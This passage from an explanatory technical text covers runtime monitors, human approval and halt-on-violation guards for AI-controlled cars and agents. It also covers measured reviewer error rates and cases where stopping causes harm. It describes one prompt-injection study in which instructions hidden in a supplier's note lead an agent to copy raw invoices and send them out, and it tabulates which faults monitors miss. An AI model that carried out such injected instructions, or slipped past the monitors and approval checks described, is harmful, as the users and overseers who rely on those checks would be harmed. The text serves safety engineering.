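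Unit types would have addressed that error more directly. In some programming languages, a programmer can declare that a number is in newton-seconds, and the compiler then rejects code that adds pound-force seconds to it without a conversion. The orbiter's numbers, however, passed from one program to another in a file. Unit types protect such a transfer only if the file names the unit and the receiving program checks it. Even then, an operator can type a number measured in pounds into a field labelled newtons.

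A cross-check compares the value with an independent source. The orbiter's onboard software calculated the same pushes correctly in metric units, so a systematic comparison would have shown a steady ratio of 4.45. Radio tracking from Earth was less useful, because it measured speed along the line of sight and the thrusters pushed mostly across it. Navigators noticed inconsistencies months before arrival, but the project never formally resolved them.

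A test stop is a simple cross-check for the braking guard. From 5 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 1.6 m, whereas b = 80 would give a stopping distance of about 0.16 m. On a wet road where full braking gives 4 m/s², the car takes about 3.1 m to stop, so the test also shows that b = 8, which passed the range check, is too high for that road.

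## Human error in configuration, operation and maintenance

A test stop reveals a wrong value of b only if somebody carries it out and acts on the result. The braking proof takes such human work for granted. It applies to a car on the road only under at least five assumptions about people:

- Technicians install the verified version on every computer that needs it.
- They configure it as the proof requires.
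- Operators know whether the guard is on, and understand its alarms.
- People use an override only in the situations its designers intended.
- Somebody reviews the assumptions whenever the vehicle, the site or the AI component changes.

In HSE's sample, 14 of the 34 incidents had their primary cause in installation, operation, maintenance or later changes.

### One server out of eight

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to copy a new program to one of eight servers. Nobody had formally verified the program, but a proof would have covered only the seven servers that had it. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which contains the US financial regulator's findings, describes how the loss came about:

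1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers.
2. In 2005 its programmers moved the code that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. They did not test Power Peg again.
3. The new program of 2012 reused the flag, an on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg.
4. The technician missed one server. Knight's procedures did not require a second technician to check, and nobody did.
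5. On 1 August the flag started the new program on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

### Configuring a verified kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Its developers have proved its C code correct. Suppose engineers run the braking guard and the AI component on one computer, and rely on seL4 to stop the AI component from overwriting b. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, explains why downloading seL4 is not enough: the proofs cover only some configurations, and isolation also depends on the design of the whole system and on how it starts up.

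Two of the project's own documents, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and seL4's *Verified Configurations*, show what the engineers have to get right.

| Choice | What the proofs need | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel build | A configuration that the proofs cover | Leaving a debugging interface on |
| Devices that write directly to memory | None, or a verified driver for each | Adding a camera with an unverified driver |
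| Access rights | Each program gets only the access it should have | Giving the AI component access to the guard's memory |
| Compiler settings | Settings that the check of the machine code supports | Changing them, so that the compiler needs trust again |
| Hardware | Untampered, within its operating conditions | Letting the processor overheat |

It is easy to make a mistake with the camera because, like many devices, it can write to memory without going through the processor. If an unverified driver gave it the wrong address, an image could overwrite b even though the kernel's code was correct. Some computers have hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations accounts for it.

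What has been proved about the seL4 kernel also depends on the computer it runs on. On a board called the Sabre Lite, the proofs establish that the kernel behaves as specified and that programs cannot read or write data without permission. On 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, they establish only the first. Engineers who moved the guard from the board to a PC would lose the proof that data is protected from unauthorized access, even though they were still using seL4.

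Unverified configurations of the seL4 kernel have had serious defects. seL4 (2024) fixed a crash in a multicore build that was "generally assumed to be working" but had not been verified or thoroughly tested. seL4 (2025) announced a fix for a fault, present since version 4.0.0, that could crash the whole system in x86 builds with virtualisation. seL4 (2026) reported in July that in some unverified x86 builds an attacker could run any code with the kernel's full privileges.

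The same release fixed a crash that also affected verified builds for 32-bit Arm processors. The kernel could try to clean up cached data for memory no longer in use. The proofs assume this operation works, so correct configuration would not have prevented the crash.

### Alarms, modes and attention

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 on the morning of the failure. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up on a risk screen. The screen did not display the limits, so only someone who already knew them could tell that Knight had exceeded them.

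Operators can also be wrong about whether a system is on, an error called mode confusion. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a Tesla driver on the road was surprised to learn that Autopilot was off when the experimenter asked the driver to turn it back on. A braking guard with a maintenance mode can cause the same error. A mechanic might switch the guard off to move the car around the workshop, and the next driver might then let the AI component drive, believing the guard is on.

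Even an operator who knows which mode a system is in may stop monitoring it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured this in a simulated cockpit. Twenty-four people steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch any the computer missed. The computer's reliability stayed at either 56% or 88% for half the participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the rest.

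When the machine's reliability alternated, people soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. They caught far fewer when its reliability was constant, with no significant difference between 56% and 88%. The researchers suggest that people form an early opinion of a machine that behaves consistently and then stop checking it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports the same effect in 40 people after about 20 minutes. This is a problem for verified systems because a good guard behaves consistently for years.

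Complacency contributed to a crash on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 s before the crash and up again about 1 s before it. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact but failed to predict her path. With 1.2 s left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to leave emergency braking to the operator.

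The car had approached at 45 mph, almost exactly the 20 m/s used in the braking example. At that speed, a car 1.2 s from an obstacle is 24 m away, and full braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to √(400 − 2 × 8 × 24) = 4 m/s. The Uber car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, or about 17 m/s. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so 4 m/s is optimistic, but it is far below 17 m/s. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and removed the second operator from its test cars.

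### Why people switch a guard off

Users notice every interruption from a guard but rarely notice the accidents it prevents, so switching it off can seem reasonable, especially to someone who has never seen a harmful request. Suppose a guard asks for approval 200 times a day, each request takes 15 s to read, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The user then spends 50 minutes a day reading requests to prevent one harmful action every 50 days.

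*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Many users also write standing rules such as "always allow Python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files as well as run tests.

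A long record of approvals is weak evidence that users are content with what an agent does. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired or short of time. Similarly, *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that some drivers place objects on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks whether they are holding it.

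### Approval as a part with an error rate

Many guards for AI agents allow a risky action if a person approves it. The theorem then guarantees only that every risky action was approved, which is true even if the reviewer approves everything. How much protection this provides depends on how often the reviewer fails, which has to be measured as it would be for any other component. A reviewer who wrongly approves 2% of bad actions and sees 500 of them will let about 10 through. The chance of stopping all 500 is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000.

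Measured error rates are much higher than 2%. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt per session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied violations that a single prompt may not reveal. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and the file name looks harmless. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Some saw an ordinary prompt, while others saw more of the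 history or a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows".

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that an AI model had not already allowed. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four types of action, such as spending money.

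| Experiment and design | Bad actions approved | Expected to pass out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 86.4% | 432 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 55.0% | 275 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full history in time order | 32.5% | 163 |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 24.2% | 121 |
| Yan, every action | 40.3% | 202 |
| Yan, actions an AI model passed on | 46.1% | 231 |
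| Yan, actions under an "ask" rule | 66.8% | 334 |

The rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic's testers were not protecting their own code, which may have made them careless. Hossain and colleagues made half of all requests unsafe, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work. Some of the bad actions in Yan's study were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone let the agent do. Still, no design in the table came close to 2%.

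Better prompts helped in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, mostly because they showed more information. Stating the consequence as well added about 8 percentage points, but this further gain could be due to chance. However, participants took longer to decide (a median of 33 s, up from 16 s) and approved fewer legitimate requests (85.8%, down from 91.7%). Writing rules in advance did not help Yan's participants, largely because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests.

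Anthropic instead uses an AI classifier to review the actions. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic sells the product, and the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use may differ. Adding a human reviewer would have helped little, because testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all commands. As with redundant sensors, two reviewers that tend to miss the same things protect less than their separate error rates suggest.

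### Changes that leave the code alone

The braking guard can become unsafe even if its code does not change. Each row of the table starts with a car travelling at 20 m/s, 27 m from the obstacle, a state in which the guard permits one more cycle.

| Change | Assumption that becomes false | Car's speed at impact (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: a van that brakes at 6 m/s² | Braking of at least 8 m/s² | 10.0 |
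| Site: a yard where a forklift approaches at 5 m/s | The obstacle stays put | 10.3 |
| AI model: a larger one slows the shared processor | A cycle takes at most 0.1 s, not 0.5 s | 11.3 |

The guard assumes nothing about what the AI component proposes, but the proof assumes that the guard runs on time. A larger model can break that assumption, as in the last row, by taking up processor time the guard needs.

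According to Kroll and colleagues, when Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the successful performance of MCAS in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence, although the 737 MAX version had key differences. Kroll and colleagues add that risk models often use failure rates for properly maintained parts but leave out the maintenance itself. The braking value b in a guard also depends on maintenance, because somebody has to replace worn tyres and brake pads.

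### Remedies

A program can check the configuration against the proof's assumptions. Before starting, the car could compute a checksum of the installed guard and abort if it differs from that of the verified version. Comparing checksums across Knight's eight servers would have exposed the one with the old program. seL4 includes ready-made configuration files for its verified builds, and in 2026 its developers changed two default settings to match those builds. For the Sabre Lite board, they have also proved that the start-up program sets up access rights as a formal description specifies, though people still have to write that description correctly.

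An interlock makes a dangerous combination impossible instead of just forbidding it. For example, engineers could wire the car so that the AI component has no power unless the guard is running. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it did not stop the orders, and the firm ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores standing permissions as broad as "always allow Python", though users can still leave that mode. After the Tempe crash, Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking available during tests and brought back the second operator. The NTSB judged that the braking reduced the risk, but did not measure by how much.

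With independent double entry, two people type each setting separately and a program compares the results. If each person mistypes one value in 200 and their errors are independent, both will mistype the same setting about once in 40,000 settings, and the program will miss the error only if they type the same wrong number. This should work better than asking a colleague to check the first entry, because a checker who almost never finds a mistake is likely to become complacent. Double entry does not help if both people copy b from the data sheet of the wrong car. Neither Knight's failure nor the Tempe crash tested double entry, so the case for it here rests on this arithmetic.

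Finally, developers can publish a list of what they have proved, what they have not and what they trust, as Keles wants for every claim of verification. Two of the three security defects that the seL4 project fixed in July 2026 affected verified builds. Both were in operations that the project had already listed as assumptions, so users could see beforehand that faults might still occur there. Such a list is most useful when each entry includes a check and when to repeat it. For the braking guard, developers might list the assumption that full braking gives at least 8 m/s² and require a test after any change of tyres, vehicle or site.

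## How halt-on-violation works and which faults it detects

A person has to do some of the checks on such a list, but a runtime monitor can repeat others many times a second. Under a halt-on-violation rule, a failed check stops the system or switches it to a fallback controller. The braking guard already follows such a rule, because it tests the distance in every cycle and brakes if the test fails. Engineers can extend the rule so that the guard also brakes when a checksum fails or two sensors disagree.

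### The monitoring cycle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its distance sensor is accurate to within 5 m. One cycle has four steps:

1. Read: the guard collects the new readings and checks that they arrived on time. The distance reading is 33 m.
2. Estimate the state: the reading puts the obstacle between 28 and 38 m away. In the previous cycle the guard had worked out a range of 31 to 37 m, and the car has moved 2 m since, which gives 29 to 35 m. Only distances from 29 to 35 m fit both ranges.
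3. Test the condition: the shortest possible distance, 29 m, is above the threshold of 27 m.
4. Permit or hand over: the guard passes on the AI component's command. If the test had failed, the fallback controller would have braked.

### Simplex, shielding and ModelPlex

Engineers have used this cycle since the 1990s in the Simplex architecture, first developed to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Simplex has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't need to do the same job as the advanced one. The braking car's fallback, for example,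 can only stop the car.

Shielding leaves the AI component in control and rejects or changes individual actions. Suppose the car is 27.3 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the AI component asks to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one cycle. Accelerating and then braking to a stop would take 27.5 m, so the request fails. A Simplex monitor would hand over to the fallback, which brakes. A shield could instead let the car hold its speed for one cycle, because doing that and then braking to a stop would take only 27 m.

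A system that corrects single actions may switch back and forth rapidly, which is called chattering. The braking guard chatters mildly when it releases the brakes for one cycle at 1.5 s and then brakes again. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives chattering as one reason to prefer Simplex on small computers with strict deadlines. A Simplex monitor can avoid chattering by setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it.

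Neither design determines which conditions the monitor should test. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive them from the same model that the safety proof uses. They start from the statement "some run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one". A theorem prover then turns this statement into plain arithmetic, and proves that any pair of states that passes the arithmetic test also satisfies the statement. For a braking car with exact sensors, the test would include

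v′ = v − bt

d′ = d − vt + bt²/2

where v′ and d′ are the speed and distance after t seconds. The method produces three kinds of monitor:

- A controller monitor tests each proposed command before it takes effect.
- A model monitor tests, after each cycle, whether the observed change fits the model.
- A prediction monitor tests whether the system will stay safe until the next cycle even if it departs from the model by up to a stated amount.

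The tests require little computation. The controller monitors for a water tank, a cruise control, a robot and a speed limiter contained between 12 and 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations. There is less evidence for prediction monitors, because Mitsch and Platzer derived one only for the water tank.

A simulation applied two of the monitors to a tank that must not overflow. The controller set the flow every 2 s. At 4 s it commanded an unsafe flow, which the controller monitor rejected, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 s, a disturbance added water that the model did not include. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was allowed. The model monitor detected it at 14 s, after a full cycle. The tank had not overflowed by then, but only because the disturbance was small.

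### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes the limits of a monitor that observes a program's steps and can intervene only by stopping the program. Because the monitor must decide using only the steps taken so far, it can enforce a policy only if every forbidden run reaches a step after which no continuation could make the run acceptable. Such policies are called safety properties.

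A monitor can enforce the rule "never send a message after reading a file" by stopping the program just before it sends the message. "Every customer who pays receives the service" is a liveness property, which the monitor cannot enforce by halting the program. After a payment, the monitor can block every action except providing the service, but the program can still do nothing. However long the customer has waited, the service might still come, so the monitor can never identify a step at which the run has definitely gone wrong. Stopping the program would guarantee that the customer never receives the service.

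A monitor with more power can enforce more. For example, it could hold the payment back until the seller has delivered.

A monitor that can only stop a program also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but stopping the program cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing. Stopping the program would enforce the rule if it counted program steps instead of seconds.

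A moving car poses the same difficulty because it keeps rolling after its program stops. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's result by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The braking guard can block a command to continue but can only observe the distance shrinking, so it must block any command that would make a crash unavoidable.

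Schneider also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with it. If an AI agent can send data by e-mail or web request, a monitor that checks only e-mail does not enforce the rule about messages.

### Acting while recovery is possible

The obvious condition to monitor is the requirement itself, but by the time it fails, the car has hit the obstacle. A warning distance helps little if it is too short. If the monitor trips at 5 m, the car hits the obstacle at

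√(20² − 2 × 8 × 5) = √320 ≈ 18 m/s,

or about 64 km/h.

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can still keep the system safe from there. At 20 m/s, the car's state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least 25 m away. The monitor has to test whether the state will still be recoverable at the next check, so the guard's threshold includes vε.

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues divide all states into four regions. The table applies these regions to a car travelling at 20 m/s whose brakes slow it at between 8 and 10 m/s².

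| Region | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Safeable | The fallback can wait another cycle and still guarantee safety | 27 m or more |
| Critical | The fallback can guarantee safety only by acting now | 25 to 27 m |
| Unsafe | No action guarantees safety, but the car may still stop in time | 20 to 25 m |
| Fail | A crash is unavoidable or has happened | Less than 20 m |

A monitor that acts only in the critical region leaves the AI component as much freedom as the guarantee allows. For most machines, however, there is no simple formula for the edge of the recoverable region, so engineers have to estimate it.

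### A pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) describe two physical systems they built, in which a neural network and the safety monitor share one chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts, keeps faults or attacks on the network's side from reaching the monitor.

The first system is a pendulum that must stay upright on the end of a rotating arm. The network balances it, with a simple linear controller as the fallback. The researchers approximated the recoverable region as a four-dimensional ellipsoid over the two angles and their rates of change. From this they calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor runs every 2 ms. It switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when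 the index is below 0.1, which prevents frequent switching. It also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In a recorded run, somebody pushed the pendulum and the network drove it toward instability. The fallback stabilized it, and the network then resumed control.

This monitor tests the current state, although strictly it should test the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues accepted this because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was well inside the true region, and in their experiments one step never carried the pendulum out of that region. In simulation they varied the model's parameters by 5% and could recover from every state they sampled on the ellipsoid's boundary. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

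The second system is a small rover that drives itself along a 20 m corridor. Its monitor receives laser distance readings from a lidar sensor ten times a second. The monitor limits the rover to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and 1 m/s in a closer one, and stops it in the closest. A person must then approve a restart. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands, to at most 2 m/s. The monitor limited the speed near walls, and the rover still reached the end.

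The zones at the rover's sides were deliberately narrow, because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. The researchers justified this by assuming that the network would keep to its normal top speed of 1 m/s. The attack made that assumption false, so the rover's safe passage at higher speed is less reassuring than it seems. A guard designed without assumptions about the AI component would need side zones wide enough for the rover's full speed of about 3 m/s.

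The experiments also left out sensor faults. If the lidar overestimated the distance to obstacles, the monitor would allow too much speed. The researchers recommend a separate monitor for the sensors. They describe individual runs, which show that the design can work but not how often it fails.

### Monitoring the assumptions

The rover's monitor tests whether speed and distance stay within set limits, but not whether the wheels grip as well as they did when the researchers chose those limits. A system can therefore meet its specification even when the assumptions behind that specification are wrong.

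A model monitor may detect weak brakes too late to prevent a crash. Suppose the car is 27 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s on the wet road, where full braking gives only 4 m/s². Its motion fits the model until the guard first applies the brakes at 25 m. A tenth of a second later, the model predicts a speed of 19.2 m/s, but the true speed is 19.6 m/s. With an exact speedometer, the monitor would detect the mismatch immediately. If each speed reading could be off by 1 m/s, it would need six cycles. Either way, the only fallback is to brake, and the car is already braking, so the alarm cannot prevent the crash.

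The alarm would be useful if an earlier full stop on the same road triggered it, because the guard could then set b to 4 before the next obstacle. A prediction monitor could also prevent the crash, but only if somebody had configured it to account for brakes that weak. Mitsch and Platzer stress that no monitor can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how far the real system may depart from the model.

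*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends this approach to the program that runs on the machine. Its tools produce a verified controller and verified monitors from a verified model, so safety depends on whether the physical environment fits the model, which the monitors check while the system runs. Generating the software this way removes many possible errors, but the monitors still cannot measure how strong the brakes are before they are applied.

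Once a model monitor raises an alarm, no action is proven safe any longer. ModelPlex starts the fallback anyway. Fulton and Platzer let their learning algorithm choose freely again, because an action that was safe in the model may no longer be the best one. In a refined version, they reward the algorithm for reducing the gap between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. In experiments, this quickly returned the system to known safe states, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

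### When aircraft leave the model

Kouskoulas and colleagues gave their controller a rule for events that the model excludes. They tested it with ACAS X, a system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The controller has seven plans, such as descending at 1,500 ft per minute or more and then at 2,500 or more. In each cycle it calculates which plans would stay safe indefinitely, allowing the pilot up to five seconds to respond.

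While the situation is safeable, the controller does not interfere with ACAS X. In a critical state, it favours a plan that the proof covers. If an unexpected event has left no such plan, it calculates the smallest vertical separation that each plan could lead to and chooses the plan with the largest minimum. For example, it would choose a plan that guarantees 60 ft over one that guarantees 20 ft, though both fall short of the required 100 ft.

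The researchers first simulated encounters in which ACAS X could have given safe advice but did not. When sensor noise stayed within the limits assumed in the proofs, the safety controller prevented every near-collision.

In a further test, the safety controller was set to assume perfect tracking but received noisy data. In one encounter, the horizontal distance between the aircraft fell from 600 to 500 ft while the estimated distance rose from 50 to 800 ft. Across 12,109 simulated encounters, ACAS X alone had near-collisions in about 90%. Adding the safety controller reduced this to about 45%, and the safety controller alone did better still. Choosing the least bad plan therefore prevented many near-collisions even when the tracking assumption was false. But the controller calculates separations from the same noisy position estimates, so they are not guarantees about the real aircraft.

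The benefit was much smaller in ordinary traffic, where such encounters are rare. Across 500,000 simulated encounters based on typical US flights, the near-collision rate fell from 1.69 to 1.63 per 10,000, which could be due to chance. The tests used a 2016 version of ACAS X, and its developers later made the tracking more stable.

### Which faults a halt rule detects

The table covers the faults described so far. It assumes a guard with ModelPlex monitors, several sensors to compare, range checks, repeated checksums, duplicate execution and a separate timer. "Late" means the alarm may come when the fallback can no longer prevent an accident.

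| Fault | Halt rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement omits the car behind | Misses | The monitor tests the same requirement |
| The specification omits vε | Misses | The monitor uses the same formula |
| The theorem has an impossible starting condition | Detects | No state meets the condition, so the first check fails |
| The proof checker accepted a false proof | Misses | The monitor does not recheck proofs |
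| The AI component proposes an unsafe action, for example because of a back door or damaged weights | Detects | The controller monitor refuses the action |
| The brakes are weaker than assumed | Late | The weakness shows only during braking |
| The obstacle approaches at 5 m/s | Late | With a 5 m error bound, the mismatch takes 21 cycles to show |
| One reading is far off | Detects | The reading does not fit the expected motion |
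| A lone sensor has a constant bias or slow drift | Misses | The readings still change as expected |
| A lone sensor freezes | Late | The mismatch takes six cycles to show at 20 m/s |
| Readings stop arriving | Detects | The timer runs out |
| Readings arrive late | Detects | The time stamps are old, if the readings carry any |
| Camera software takes a pedestrian for a shadow | Misses | The data contain no obstacle |
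| One of several sensors is wrong | Detects | The sensors disagree |
| All sensors have the same error | Misses | The sensors agree |
| Computers receive different values | Detects | The computers exchange and compare their values |
| A bit flips in a stored constant | Detects | The checksum fails |
| The processor miscalculates | Detects | A second run gives a different result, unless it repeats the error |
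| Somebody enters b = 80 instead of 8 | Detects | The value is outside the permitted range |
| A map contains an outdated speed limit | Misses | The value is intact and plausible |
| A tool acknowledges an update that failed | Misses | A successful update produces the same reply |
| The guard runs too slowly | Detects | The separate timer runs out |
| The guard is off, bypassed or not installed | Misses | Nothing applies the rule |
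| A person approves a harmful action | Misses | The rule treats approval as permission |

Most of the misses occur because the monitor relies on the same specification or data as the guard. If the specification omits the car behind, a monitor derived from it doesn't check for that car either. If the monitor uses the guard's only distance sensor, the sensor's errors affect both.

A monitor needs independent information to detect such errors in data. Reading a record back would expose the failed update, and a radar might detect the pedestrian whom the camera software missed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception because copies of a learned component can share design faults. Comparing sensors still has the limits described in "Redundant sensors and the faults they share". If a requirement is missing, more sensors don't help until somebody adds it.

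### The cost of false alarms

A monitor also stops the system when nothing is wrong. Suppose a car's monitor makes ten checks a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. It will stop the car about once every 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would have about 14,400 false stops a year. Adding tests makes false stops more frequent. With twenty independent tests in place of each check, each with the same false alarm rate, a car would stop about every 1.4 hours.

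Some false alarms come from the way engineers build monitors. When a theorem prover simplifies the exact condition, it may produce a stricter one, and Fulton and Platzer note that the monitor may then reject behaviour that fits the model. A monitor based on a model that assumes perfect sensors will also often raise false alarms, because real readings never match the predictions exactly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include expected errors and disturbances in the model, so that only larger ones cause an alarm.

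How much error to allow is a trade-off. Suppose the monitor compares each distance reading with an accurate prediction, and the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m. The table shows the effect of different error limits for a car travelling at 20 m/s.

| Largest permitted difference | Average time between false alarms | Distance driven before the monitor detects a frozen sensor |
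|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 26 minutes | 6 m |
| 5 m | 48 hours | 6 m |
| 6 m | 14,000 hours | 8 m |

On these assumptions, raising the limit from 4 to 6 m nearly eliminates false alarms and delays detection of a frozen sensor by only 2 m. Real sensors often produce more extreme errors than a normal distribution predicts, so the actual gain would probably be smaller.

The guard could instead stop only after two failed checks in a row. It would then react one cycle later, which adds 2 m to the threshold at 20 m/s. If false alarms were independent, their rate would fall from one in a million to one in a trillion, or one false stop in about 3,200 years of driving. However, false alarms often have a lasting cause. Spray that covers a sensor for half a second would make five checks fail in a row, so the guard would still trigger a false stop.

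False alarms give drivers a reason to switch the guard off. If a real fault occurs once every 10,000 hours and a false alarm once every 28 hours, drivers will get about 360 false stops for every justified one. The section "When stopping is unsafe or too costly" covers the harm that a stop itself can do.

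## When stopping is unsafe or too costly

False stops can cause harm because stopping is not always safe. Halt-on-violation assumes that there is a safe state the system can reach from its present state, recognise with the sensors that still work, and remain in without causing harm. Designers often leave this assumption unstated.

The model behind the braking proof contains only one car and one obstacle, so any stop short of the obstacle counts as safe. A car that stops on a level crossing satisfies the theorem even if a train is coming.

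### Testing the premise

Some systems have no safe state to stop in. An aircraft in flight needs its controls, and a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing.

In other cases a safe state exists, but reaching it causes harm. Suppose a false alarm makes the guard brake a car at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s. A second car is following 10 m behind at the same speed, and its driver brakes equally hard after a 1 s reaction time. The second car hits the first before either has stopped.

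1. In the first second the front car covers 16 m and the rear car 20 m, so the gap shrinks to 6 m.
2. The front car has slowed to 12 m/s by then, while the rear car is still travelling at 20 m/s. From now on both slow at the same rate, so the gap keeps closing at 8 m/s.
3. The remaining 6 m last 0.75 s. The cars collide 1.75 s after the alarm, at a closing speed of 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

If the guard had ignored the alarm, nothing would have happened. Something similar may have occurred on real roads. In August 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled the software of 1,194 cars because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up close behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists eight collisions that may be related. Cruise disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

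Recognising a safe state can be difficult because the fault that set off the alarm may also have removed the information the system needs. A car whose distance sensor has failed can still brake to a standstill, which requires no distance readings. To pull onto the hard shoulder, however, it must detect where the shoulder is and whether anyone is standing there.

### Ariane 5, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. Both of its inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and motion, had shut down. The units, one active and one on standby, had identical hardware and software.

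The units were still running a function that aligned them before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. One of its results, which depended on horizontal velocity, had to fit into a 16-bit integer, which can hold numbers up to 32,767. Engineers had taken the software from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they thought it had a wide safety margin and they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%.

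*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) explains that the specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving the details and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 s later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, and both units met theirs when they shut down.

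Here the first part of the premise was false, because a rocket in flight has no safe state without guidance. Restarting a unit was not an option either, because it could not work out its orientation again in flight. The shutdown rule made sense for a random hardware fault, which the other unit would probably not share, but both units had the same software error. The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. That would probably have been enough here, because the hardware in both units was working and the calculation that failed no longer mattered.

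### Britain's flight-plan system, 2023

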